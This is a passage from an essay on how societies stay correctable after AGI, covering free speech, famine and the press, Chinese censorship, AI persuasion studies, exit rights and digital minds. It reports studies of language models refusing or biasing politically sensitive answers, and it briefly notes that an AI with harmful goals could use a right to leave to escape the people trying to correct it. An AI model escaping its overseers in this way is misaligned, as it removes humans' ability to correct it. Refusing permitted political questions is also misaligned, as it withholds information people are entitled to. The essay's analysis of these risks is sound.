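John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of such complaints in *On Liberty* (1859). People who silence an opinion because they think it false assume that they can't be mistaken. The opinion may be true, or contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view, which becomes a "dead dogma".

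Mill distinguished between relying on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it and relying on it while preventing those attempts. He was answering the objection that governments act on fallible beliefs all the time, so a government that bans an opinion seems to assume no more infallibility than one that levies a tax. People who think a tax is a mistake can collect evidence against it, but if the government also bans criticism of the tax, the mistake can continue however much harm it does. The freedom to criticise therefore has a better claim to special protection than most good policies do.

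In the 1890s, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce turned a similar thought into a rule that researchers should not block the way of inquiry. He thought people could break the rule without persecuting anyone, for instance by declaring that nobody will ever answer some question, or that a law has found its final form. The case for lock-in involves an institution that consults a fresh copy of its founder's AI adviser whenever new reasoning leads somewhere unexpected. Such an institution would be treating its founding values as final in the same way.

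Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, recounts how the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and natural selection as Western propaganda. The state sent biologists who disagreed to prison camps or executed them. Harvests fell, and the error lasted until after Stalin's death. China imported the same theories. Anyone could see a bad harvest, but the people who could have explained it were in prison or afraid, so correction failed at its second step, proposing an alternative.

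Critics of Mill object that truth doesn't reliably win open debates, because people accept the ideas they like. Simpson (2024), in *The Connected City of Ideas*, concedes this but argues that censors have the same weaknesses as everyone else, along with those of a central bureaucracy judging complex questions. That is nearly enough for correctability, because a true criticism doesn't have to win at once as long as people can still find it when the accepted view starts to fail. The comparison would change if an AI system judged claims far better than either the public or the officials. But people could confirm this only by checking its judgments against the evidence and arguments it had rejected, which they couldn't do if it had removed them.

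### Laws as experiments

In *Epistemología de la Democracia*, the Spanish translation of a 2006 essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2022) explains how dissent works as part of a larger system. She starts from the fact that information about public problems is scattered among many people. Air pollution, for example, affects people differently depending on their age, their work and where they live. Each person knows some of the effects, and no central office has information about all of them. Anderson compares three models of how a democracy might gather this knowledge.

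The oldest of these models is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, judge independently, vote for the option they believe is correct, and are right more than half the time on average, then the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Anderson objects that the theorem works even if all the voters are alike, so it doesn't account for the value of their different experiences. It also makes discussion look like a threat to voters' independence, although a free press and public debate are part of democracy. And it represents only the moment of voting, with no need for later elections because it implies that majorities are almost infallible.

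A newer theorem, "diversity trumps ability", states that under certain conditions a random group of varied problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individual ones. This model gives diversity and discussion a role, but Anderson prefers a third, from the philosopher John Dewey, because it also includes feedback. Dewey treats a law as an experiment. The majority adopts it as a best guess, the consequences show whether the guess was good, and the people who can change the law learn the results through elections, protests and the press.

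Anderson's example is Medicare Part D, the American programme that helps older people pay for prescription drugs. When Congress passed it, most people thought lack of money was the main obstacle to getting medicine. Few foresaw that having many subsidised private plans, each with its own rules and forms, would confuse the people the programme was meant to help. Legislators could learn about this confusion only from people who tried to use the programme.

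Dissent is therefore useful before, during and after a vote. Anderson, quoted in CounterPunch's *Epistemic Democracy* (2020), writes that majority rule "does not pretend to have fully answered those objections" that it overrides. The losing side has already said what it expects to go wrong, so it knows where to look for the first signs. A group that silences some of its members loses this help even if its votes are otherwise fair. Anderson describes community groups in South Asia that manage shared forests but keep women from taking part, and so make decisions without using what the women know about them.

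### Famine and the press

The best-known evidence that criticism can correct large errors comes from the study of famine. The economist Amartya Sen argues that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a reasonably free press. Newspapers report where people are starving, and elections give the government a reason to act. India has had no major famine since independence. China had neither democracy nor a free press during its famine of 1958 to 1961. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, by Besley and Burgess, cites estimates of 16.5 to 29.5 million extra deaths in that famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen adds that false reports from local officials led China's leaders to believe they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. The leaders had punished bad news, which kept the truth from them as well as from the public.

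After 1880, British administrators in India wrote detailed Famine Codes, which told local officials what warning signs to look for and how to provide relief. Major famines still occurred in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. The codes worked better after independence, when officials answered to elected governments and a growing press, although independence also changed much else in India.

Critics have produced counterexamples. In *Democracy and Famine* (2011), the political scientist Olivier Rubin examines deadly food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether they refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy must function to count, so his claim is harder to test than it first appears. Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out a more troubling limit. Ordinary hunger and disease kept India's death rate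 so far above China's normal rate that the extra deaths every eight years outnumbered those from the Chinese famine. Journalists report sudden disasters more readily than steady ones, so they are less likely to report a small monthly underpayment to a minority of households.

Besley and Burgess tested the link between newspapers and relief more directly by comparing how the governments of India's 16 major states responded to bad harvests and floods from 1958 to 1992. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. When food production fell by 10 per cent, a state with median newspaper circulation increased its public distribution of food by 1 per cent, while a state at the 75th percentile increased it by 2.28 per cent. Relief spending after floods also rose more where circulation was higher.

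Besley and Burgess found that the whole effect came from newspapers in regional languages, which cover local events and reach local people. Papers in Hindi and English made no significant difference. This makes it less likely that the effect arises only because richer or better-educated states have both more newspapers and better governments, since it is hard to think of a hidden cause that would affect one group of papers and not the other. The pattern also held when they used only the variation in circulation that newspaper ownership could explain, though this method assumes that ownership affects relief only through circulation. The study is not an experiment, and the extra food was small compared with the lost harvest, but it is better evidence than a comparison of two countries.

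The economists' explanation also connects the press to the power to remove rulers. In their mathematical model, some politicians help the needy only if it improves their chances of re-election. These politicians make an effort when voters are likely to hear about it and the election result is in doubt. If they are certain to win or lose, they do nothing, however good the newspapers are. The data fit this model fairly well. States responded more strongly to shocks where turnout was higher and party competition was closer, and they distributed about 15 per cent more food in election years and the years just before them.

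### Speech without organisation

A government might allow criticism but prevent its critics from acting together. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that Chinese censors were doing roughly this. In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from a popular video game to the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei. Within these topics, the researchers found 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event that set off each one.

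In their study of Chinese censorship, King and colleagues describe the Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains". When a burst of posts concerned protest or some other collective action, the share that censors removed was 27 percentage points higher than at other times. For bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual. In three cases that involved collective action, censors removed about 80 per cent of posts, whether they attacked the government or supported it. In three policy debates, including one about the one-child policy, they removed about 10 per cent of both kinds. They left up a post that called a city government shameless and corrupt, but deleted false rumours that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent crowds out to buy salt.

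Censorship was the one policy that people could not safely criticise even as individuals. Censors removed attacks on themselves at a consistently high rate.

UC San Diego's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* summarises a later experiment by the same researchers. They opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, randomly assigning the types of post to accounts. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 per cent more likely to disappear than posts on other subjects, while criticism of the government made no significant difference.

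The first study could not measure arrests, threats, automatic keyword filters or what people chose not to write, and the researchers suspected that the missing discussions were the ones the government cared about most. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) points out that many of the posts coincided with official consultations, in which the government had asked for criticism, and therefore recommends a more cautious version of the claim. The experiment answers part of this objection, because its researchers chose the events themselves, including a corruption investigation. The original data are from 2011, so they don't show how much criticism Chinese censors allow today.

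Rulers can use criticism to learn which officials steal and which policies make people angry, so individual speech can help correct the mistakes that rulers also want to correct. But separate complaints, however many there are, won't correct a mistake that benefits the rulers. People have to organise to find candidates who will take up the complaints, and to bring protesters onto the streets if the losers of an election refuse to leave office. The guarantee must therefore cover parties, unions, campaign groups and peaceful protest as well as speech.

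The Chinese system also needed many censors, up to 1,000 at a single site, who read posts by hand and usually removed the offending ones within a day. The researchers thought no automated method of the time could match the censors' accuracy. Language models can now do much of this reading, so a government no longer needs so many censors to tell a complaint from the beginnings of a movement.

### How criticism reaches policy

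Freedom to speak and organise does not ensure that criticism reaches the people who make decisions. Shearmur (2023) argues in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems* that Popper thought anyone might have a pertinent criticism of public policy, but never explained which institutions would carry it from ordinary citizens to decision-makers. Shearmur distinguishes working out what is wrong with a proposal from expressing a feeling about it. He thinks existing democracies do little to help with the first, and social media have made matters worse. Citizens also depend on experts whose knowledge is fallible but hard for outsiders to assess, and who may be right that a popular reform can't work.

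Freedom to organise helps keep a society correctable. Anderson credits political parties with turning scattered concerns into a manageable list of proposals. But elections are poorly suited to correcting a single rule, because voters have to judge everything the government has done with one vote. If only 3 per cent of people live in shared households, for example, parties might not find it worth campaigning on their behalf.

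Shearmur wants citizens to be able to question the claims that affect them and get answers, with someone to help them put their concerns in a form that officials can respond to. One could turn this into a modest guarantee that a body independent of the office under criticism must accept complaints, have the power to demand records, and publish a reasoned reply by a deadline. A court, an ombudsman or a committee of legislators could do the job, so the choice can be left to ordinary law.

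AI could make such a body much more useful. An assistant could help someone with little education turn a vague grievance into a documented case, and could find many other households with the same shortfall. But AI could also produce huge numbers of plausible complaints for anyone who wanted to bury the real ones, and the office might then use AI to answer them all without anyone learning from them. A duty to reply is worth having only if a person with authority to change the policy reads at least the recurring complaints.

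### AI that persuades

Mill assumed that the people trying to change one another's minds had roughly similar powers. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how far this still holds in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Almost 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments, which covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, or using a larger model, had less effect. Models were most persuasive when they supplied a great deal of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

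*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on voters in real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, talking with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the measured effect of political advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

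Campaigns can't expect these results from everyone. The participants had agreed to hold a conversation, while most voters can ignore a chatbot as easily as a leaflet, and rival campaigns can use the same tools. Persuasion is also how a society corrects its beliefs, so a ban on persuasive AI would block good arguments along with bad ones. The danger is greatest where one side controls the training of models that people already consult. That side would not have to win voters' attention, and voters might not know that anyone was trying to persuade them.

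### Many assistants with the same mistake

Governments already influence what AI models tell people, sometimes without trying to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that government control of the press affects models through the text they learn from. Two of the studies audited commercial products. Questions in Chinese produced more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports on the website solomonmg that current models complete memorised phrases from state-coordinated media at considerably higher rates than older models.

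China also regulates language models directly. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the other five at most 2.8 per cent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause, although Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation was. Chinese rules require a security assessment for any service with the "capacity for social mobilization", the same concern that King and colleagues found among the censors of 2011.

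Competition between companies does not necessarily solve the problem. The research institute CEIAS reports that 611 generative AI services had registered with China's internet regulator by November 2025, as each had to do before launching. American companies have no such regulator, yet their models can share a bias too. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which one model criticised several leaders, including Turkey's president, but refused every request to criticise Xi Jinping and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. The reason given in one refusal was that such criticism could be illegal in China. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the research, attributes the same tendency to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

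### A worked example of shared error

Condorcet's theorem helps show why a shared bias matters. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether to keep a policy, and each independently has a 52 per cent chance of being right. The expected number of correct votes is about 521, with a standard deviation of about 16. A correct majority needs 501 votes, so the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, even though each voter does only slightly better than chance.

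If everyone now follows the same AI adviser, which is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 80 per cent of the time, even though each voter is much better informed than before. The difference grows if the society votes on the same question again. Independent voters who form a fresh judgment each time have only about a 1 per cent chance of reaching the wrong result twice in a row. An adviser with a fixed flaw repeats its mistake, so the chance that every vote goes wrong stays at 20 per cent however often people vote.

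| Where the voters get their judgment | Majority right | Majority wrong twice running |
|---|---|---|
| All judge independently, each right 52% of the time | 90% | 1% |
| All follow one adviser, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% |
| A third follow each of three advisers with unrelated flaws | 90% | 10% |
| A third follow each of three advisers with partly shared flaws | 87% | 13% |
| 101 follow one adviser, 900 judge independently at 52% | 80% | 19% |
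| 101 follow one adviser, 900 judge independently at 60% | over 99% | almost 0% |

All the advisers in the table are right 80 per cent of the time. In the fourth row, all three advisers are wrong together on one question in ten, and their other errors are unrelated. In the fifth, only 100 of the 1,000 voters follow the adviser, but they decide nearly every vote because the other 900 split almost evenly. If each of those 900 is right 60 per cent of the time, they can outvote the adviser's followers when the adviser is wrong. A society can therefore tolerate a popular adviser if enough people have good information from other sources.

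Real voters are never fully independent, and independence doesn't help if something misleads most of them. If each voter were right 48 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 10 per cent of the time. Public debate can make people more accurate, which is why Anderson resists any model that treats it as contamination. The example illustrates the danger of a shared source of error that debate doesn't correct. In practice, people who suffer from a bad policy would notice problems between votes. But if they ask the same adviser whether the policy is working, the adviser's flaw affects the feedback as well as the original decision.

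### What the guarantee has to cover

Although a constitution can't make people consult several AI advisers, it can stop the government from deciding which political answers an adviser may give, and it can protect the right to build, use and test rival ones. The state may still need to license AI for other reasons, such as keeping instructions for biological weapons out of circulation, but the licence must depend on the dangerous capability and not on what the system tells people about their rulers. Outsiders also need to be able to compare systems, because advisers that share a flaw appear to give independent opinions until someone tests them.

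Even an adviser with no political bias could narrow the range of what people think. Simpson imagines a communication network that almost everyone uses because it is cheap and convenient. Nobody censors it, but it pushes all messages into a similar style and format, and Simpson argues that this would make it harder to think deeply and independently. If most people drafted their letters, speeches and complaints with one assistant, something similar could happen without any rule against other ways of writing.

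Having several advisers is of limited use if they all depend on the government's account of events. The households in the example need to see how the system calculates payments, or at least to submit test cases and compare the results. Journalists need the totals, and rival AI systems need the same data. Some records, such as medical histories and current police investigations, have to remain secret. But if the office that made the mistake also decides what is secret, it can hide the mistake, so someone outside that office has to review its secrecy decisions.

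People also need to be able to think and talk in private. Most people try out a doubt on a friend before they announce it, and many now try it out on an AI assistant. If the government can read those conversations, it can identify an opposition before its members have met. A right to speak publicly does not help someone who has decided it is safer not to raise a doubt at all. The usual objection is that privacy also protects people who plan violence, but a court can authorise searches of particular people on particular grounds. This leaves everyone else's conversations private, unlike an AI system that reads everything to look for plots.

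Formal freedom has other limits. People need some education and a secure income to make much use of it, and an elected government can limit criticism in the press without censorship by having its allies buy the newspapers.

### Elections without criticism

To run the subtraction test in reverse, suppose a society has regular elections, independent courts, open borders and a procedure for amending its constitution, but its government can forbid people to criticise it, organise against it or investigate its work. The government forbids anyone to publish comparisons of income payments.

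Each shared household can see that it has little money, but can't tell whether the system has made a mistake or whether everyone receives the same. The other voters hear nothing and re-elect the government. A household could go to court, but it would need records that it has no right to see. Some people might leave, which would suggest that something was wrong but not what. Nobody could campaign for a constitutional amendment. The error lasts as long as the government wants it to, so the guarantee belongs in the core.

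Most of its parts also pass the test separately. If people may speak but not organise, voters know about the underpayment but have no opposition party that could put it right. If they may speak and organise but have no access to records, they can't prove their complaint when the government dismisses it as a rumour. Private communication is a closer case, because surveillance does less harm where courts reliably protect everyone who speaks out. But an employee of the contractor who knows about the missing money still risks losing their job and might tell a journalist only in confidence, so people need at least enough privacy to do that.

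How much a society needs AI advice from more than one source depends on how its people form their opinions. If most of them still rely on newspapers, colleagues and their own experience, they can correct a dominant assistant's errors, but they probably can't if they ask it what is true, whether the government is doing well and what to write to their representative. A rule against political licensing would deal with a monopoly that the government had created, but a private company could become just as dominant by offering the best product. No guarantee of free speech would prevent that, so it requires limits on concentrated power.

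## The right to leave

A household that the income system underpays can complain and vote against the government, but it gets nothing until enough other people agree with it. To move to a society with a better system, it needs only that society's consent.

A right to leave covers religious communities, employers and AI providers as well as countries. A group may also want to leave together and found a community with different rules. If the group takes territory with it, residents of that territory who would rather have stayed need a right to leave the new community. People also need to be able to come back, because few will try an alternative if the move is final. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) covers leaving one's country and returning to it, but it gives nobody a general right to enter another.

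Leaving protects the people who go, even if their society never admits its mistake. It also signals to those who stay that something is wrong, and it threatens rulers with the loss of people they need. Whether exit belongs among the core guarantees depends on how far these effects would persist after AGI.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the subject its standard terms in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing firm, organisation or state can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Hirschman notes in a dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (2008), that they can also do both.

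Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education and can afford a private school are often the first to leave. They would also have complained most effectively, and officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Schoppa notes in *Taking Voice Seriously* that Hirschman described the relationship as "hydraulic", because releasing pressure through exit leaves less for voice. Loyalty slows this loss by leading some people who could leave to stay and complain.

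Hirschman lived through such a loss as a young Jew who left Germany after Hitler took power. In a passage that Heins (2020) quotes, he recalls that most of the young emigrated and left a severely weakened community behind. Their emigration saved lives but did not correct anything in Germany. Hirschman thought repressed guilt about leaving might be the true origin of his book, although he found the guilt absurd because nobody could have used voice effectively by then.

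Preventing people from leaving does not guarantee that more of them will speak up. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1974 that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak, and that many who stay say nothing.

### East Germany

East Germans could escape until 1961, had very little chance of leaving for the next 28 years, and could leave again in 1989. The table gives West German counts from German History in Documents and Images' *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)*.

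| Year | People who moved from East to West Germany | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 331,390 | Workers' uprising |
| 1960 | 199,188 | Border within Berlin still open |
| 1961 | 207,026 | East Germany builds the Berlin Wall in August |
| 1962 | 21,365 | First full year of the Wall |
| 1983 | 11,343 | Lowest figure of the period |
| 1984 | 40,974 | Government lets more people go |
| 1989 | 343,854 | Hungary opens its border and the Wall falls |

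Around 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Refugee Movement (1950-1963)*. Zeitzeugen Brandenburg's *Fluchtbewegung aus der DDR und dem Ostsektor von Berlin 1950 bis 1988* (2025) gives a total of 3.85 million for 1950 to 1961. West Germany registered about two-thirds of these, or 2.6 million people, in its emergency reception procedure, so the two totals differ mainly in whom they count. By East Germany's own figures, about 580,000 people moved the other way between 1951 and 1961.

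East Germany struggled to replace the people who left in the 1950s, but its government built a wall instead of reforming. Rulers who need their people have a reason to treat them well, but also a reason to lock them in. The threat of exit can therefore put steady pressure on rulers only if something stops them from closing the border.

After 1961, the East German government controlled who could leave. In the 1980s it increasingly let critics go to relieve pressure at home, as Hirschman's early theory would predict. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* studies the 1983 reform, which led about 65,200 citizens to leave, and finds that crime fell at first but that the departures later created new problems for the regime. People who stayed had seen neighbours win permission to leave by making trouble, and more of them tried to cross the border illegally.

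In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans on holiday in Hungary began to leave through it. Protests in Leipzig and other cities grew over the same months. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, concluded that leaving ("exit") and protest ("voice") had together brought down the regime, although people had earlier experienced them mainly as alternatives. He acknowledged that the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack had used these events to challenge his model, which treated exit and voice mostly as rivals. The departures showed everyone how many others were unhappy and that the state was losing control. Some marchers shouted "We want out" and others "We're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman could mean "You won't get rid of us".

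The two groups did not always cooperate. In September a Berlin newspaper reported that would-be emigrants and reformers were marching separately in Leipzig. But the distinction between exit and voice is not sharp. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under a dictatorship. Hirschman also cites the historian Rebecca Scott on slaves in Cuba after 1880 who won their freedom by suing their masters for breaking a new law on their treatment.

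East Germany had unusually favourable conditions for exit. West Germany shared its language, was much richer and gave East Germans citizenship on arrival, and in 1989 the Soviet Union did not send troops to save the regime.

### A world of many communities

The philosopher Robert Nozick made exit the basis of a political order in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any single society to be best for all of them. He imagined that everyone could create any society they liked, and that everyone in it could leave to create another. A society would last only if none of its members could think of another lasting one they would rather live in. Members who were exploited would leave, so nobody could exploit them for long.

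In the real world this becomes a framework where people may found any kind of community, including strict religious or communist ones, but may not force anyone to join or stay. Nozick wrote that "utopia will consist of utopias". Since nobody knows enough to design the best society, people would try many designs and abandon the ones they disliked. He admitted that moving and learning about other communities take effort and money, and that some communities would try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

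A less familiar step in Nozick's argument depends on people's economic value. In his imagined world, societies compete for members and will offer each person up to the value of what they contribute. After AGI, most people might contribute nothing that machines couldn't supply more cheaply. They would still be free to leave, but no society would need to compete for them.

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, applies the framework to a world with AGI. Today's world falls well short of it, because states restrict migration and own nearly all the land where anyone could found a new society. AI could make this worse by policing borders and screening all the information that reaches a population. In the extreme case, a state could design its members so that they never want to leave. Ramsahoye also describes a dilemma in which barriers that stop a large culture from absorbing a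 small one can trap the small one's members, while open borders may let one culture take over everywhere. Ramsahoye wants something like a democratic world federation to protect freedom of movement, but Hanson's worry about powerful central enforcers applies to it too.

Chandran Kukathas, another political philosopher, defends exit on grounds of conscience in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he says people's basic interest lies in "not being forced to embrace, or become implicated, in ends we find repugnant". This is a weaker claim than a right to live the life one has chosen. Pacifists can't demand that their country give up its army, but they must be able to leave a country that makes them fight. Kukathas thinks having to act against one's conscience is the worst fate a person can suffer. Schliesser agrees that it is very bad but suggests that torture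 may be worse.

Kukathas describes a good society as an archipelago of communities, some of them illiberal, with no authority entitled to impose one moral standard on them all. The freedom to leave makes this tolerable. Unlike the power to remove rulers, it protects people whose views will never win an election.

### What leaving costs

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that those who most need a right to leave are often least able to use it. In some traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that no decent life exists outside. They have the same formal right to leave as their brothers but much less chance of doing so. Because nobody expects them to leave, they also have less influence if they stay.

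Barry makes a related argument in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He accepts that a state can't prevent every loss that comes with leaving a group, such as the loss of a shared faith or of friends who cut off contact. But he thinks groups have no right to impose certain other losses, for instance by taking away a leaver's livelihood. Hutterite colonies, a type of Christian farming community, hold all property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that members whom a colony had expelled had no claim to a share of its assets, although they had worked there for years.

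Kukathas argues that people can be free to leave even when leaving is hard, and he distrusts any central authority strong enough to make it easier everywhere. Even if he is right about freedom, a right that people can't use in practice doesn't help keep a society correctable, because it neither protects them nor worries their rulers. The guarantee therefore has to include enough money to move and settle, reliable information about other places, and somewhere that must let people in. A rich post-AGI society could easily provide the money, but if it pays an income only to residents, people will lose that income when they leave. It could continue the payments for a year or two after they go. The destination is the hardest part, because no society can guarantee admission to another.

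Making exit somewhat easier may not help everyone. Schoppa discusses a proposal by the political theorist Mark Warren that governments fund exit, for example through school vouchers, so that the poor have the same choices as the rich. Schoppa argues that governments respond well when leaving is very easy, and also when it is impossible, because people then have more reason to organise. If a ruler suddenly raises the price of water, people can't switch to something else, so they protest, and a sensible ruler backs down at the first signs of trouble. Between these extremes, leaving is too hard for most people but easy enough that some of the critics go, and the government can ignore both those who leave and those who stay. Schoppa derives this pattern from theory and calls for experiments to test it. Even if he is right, preventing people from leaving so that they complain more would leave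 those whose complaints fail with no way out.

### Rulers who need no workers

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, work out when a threat to leave succeeds. Suppose a government has taken something worth 1 from a household. The household can leave and get E, stay silent and get 0, or complain at a cost c. If it complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores the complaint, in which case the household decides whether to leave. Keeping the household is worth L to the government.

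The solution starts from the last decision, where a household that the government has ignored leaves only if E is above 0. If E is 0 or less, the government can keep both the household and what it took, so it has no reason to give way. If E is above 0, it can keep only one of them, and it gives way only if L is above 1. Complaining therefore works only if the household has somewhere better to go and the government values the household more than what it took. The table uses invented values for L and E, with c at 0.1.

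| Household's position | L | E | Result | Household gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government needs it; it has somewhere to go | 3 | 0.4 | It complains and the government gives way | 0.9 |
| Government needs it; it has nowhere to go | 3 | −0.5 | It stays silent | 0 |
| Government doesn't need it; it has somewhere to go | 0.2 | 0.4 | It leaves | 0.4 |
| Government doesn't need it; it has nowhere to go | 0.2 | −0.5 | It stays silent | 0 |

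When automation makes the household dispensable, threatening to leave no longer works, and the household's result falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 is the protection it gets by actually leaving, which lasts as long as it has somewhere to go. Owners of capital might keep their leverage. Clark and colleagues describe how Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market, never had to campaign against high taxes on capital, because even Social Democratic governments knew the family could move its money abroad.

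The model assumes that L is positive, but a state that pays everyone an income might save money whenever someone left. After the Berlin Wall went up, most of the people East Germany allowed to leave were of retirement age and no longer worked. After AGI, nearly everyone could be free to leave for the same reason, because the state has no use for them. Such a state might even push its critics out, so people also need a right to stay.

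Elections can restore some of the leverage that automation removes. Clark and colleagues count voting against the government as a form of exit, and a government that needs votes has a reason to keep its citizens content even if it doesn't need their work. But opponents who move abroad may lose their votes, which makes the government more secure in office. Letting emigrants vote for some years after they leave would reduce this effect.

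Departures can still signal failure in an automated society if people hear about them and know why they happened. A government that controls the news could portray people who leave as traitors, or not mention them.

### Leaving an AI provider

People who rely on one AI assistant for advice, paperwork and much of their memory face a similar problem. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, points out that the company that trains a leading model often also owns the computers it runs on and sets the rules for using it. Months of conversations and corrections make the assistant more useful to a person, but they can't take that history to a competitor. Stanger, who writes that "a person who can leave is a citizen", wants people to be able to move it between companies as they now move a phone number.

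Moving the history would remove only one obstacle to switching. Many people would ask their current assistant whether a rival is better, so they might learn about the alternatives only from the product they are thinking of leaving. They could instead run a fairly capable model at home on a new laptop chip, but Stanger notes that the seller may still write and revise the AI's permissions. Switching also won't correct a bias that all the large providers share.

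Stanger also proposes that public libraries and other local institutions run their own small AI systems, so that people who leave have an alternative. These systems would have limited computing power and mandates that expire unless a local board renews them. Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. The systems would probably be less capable than the leading commercial ones.

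The threat of exit may work better against an AI company than against an automated state, because the company still needs its customers' money. This advantage disappears when the state chooses the provider. If the government has hired only one contractor to run income payments, for example, a household can't switch to a rival.

### A mind that runs on someone else's hardware

If digital minds can exist, leaving would be harder for them than for anyone else. Such a mind would run only as long as someone supplied hardware and electricity. The owner of the hardware could pause it before it asked to leave, or copy it without its consent.

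To leave, a digital mind would need another host, someone to pay the running costs, and a complete copy of its program and memories. The old host would also have to give up its copy, or a second mind would remain there, no better off. Philosophers disagree about whether the transferred copy would be the same individual. A right to leave might therefore require giving every running copy access to an outside body that could order a transfer, and reserving some public hardware for minds that no private host will take.

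An unconditional right to leave would be dangerous, because an AI with harmful goals could use it to escape the people trying to correct it. Limiting the right to transfers between supervised hosts would reduce that risk. Designers could also make an AI that never wanted to leave, as in Ramsahoye's extreme case. Its contentment would then be poor evidence that its owner treated it well.

### A society that nobody may leave

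To apply the subtraction test, suppose a society keeps free elections, free inquiry, dispersed power and a workable amendment procedure, but forbids its members to leave. The underpaid households can still compare their payments, organise and persuade other voters. If they succeed, the government corrects the mistake for everyone, including those who could never have afforded to move. Voters can also lift the ban on leaving.

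Those who want exit among the core guarantees can point to people who never win the vote. Suppose the law requires everyone to take part in something that a small religious minority regards as murder. Its members may argue freely for a century without persuading the majority. If the majority is wrong, it may eventually find out, but too late for most of the people it has forced to act against their conscience. Exit would have protected them at once. It would also have let them build a community that lived differently, and the majority could then have compared the results. *Karl Popper and the Really, Really Open Society*, a blog essay, goes further and argues that whole political systems should face competition, because elections within one system do little to test the system itself.

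The case for treating exit as a useful backup is that leaving rescues people without repairing the society they left. The law in the example could stay the same after the whole minority had left, and nobody would remain to oppose it. The majority could learn from other societies by reading about them, as long as inquiry was free and other societies existed. Automation strengthens this case, because exit can replace the power to remove rulers, as in the earlier illustration, only if the government gives way when people leave.

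Under a strict reading of the test, exit is only a backup where people have an effective vote and the other guarantees hold, because every mistake can still be undone without it. It is still valuable, since people will need it most when the other guarantees fail, and by then it will be too late to arrange money and a destination. Exit is more than a backup for people with no vote over the power that rules their lives, such as the girls in Okin's closed communities or the users of a dominant AI provider. If they can't leave, they have to wait for outsiders to notice the problem and decide to help.

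## Spreading power widely enough that the other guarantees hold

Rulers can close a border, cancel an election or jail a critic even where the constitution forbids it. They respect its limits when other people can impose serious consequences for breaking them. In the past, workers, officials and soldiers held most of that power, because a government could do very little without them.

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. The elected government fled after army commanders declined to defend it. Senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Millions of workers went on strike, and much of Berlin lost its water, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up within five days. His troops held the government buildings and no army opposed them, but they couldn't run the country without the cooperation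 of officials and workers.

### A ruler and two groups

Resistance on this scale is hard to organise. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) models this difficulty in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treating the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. He argues that limits on a government last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

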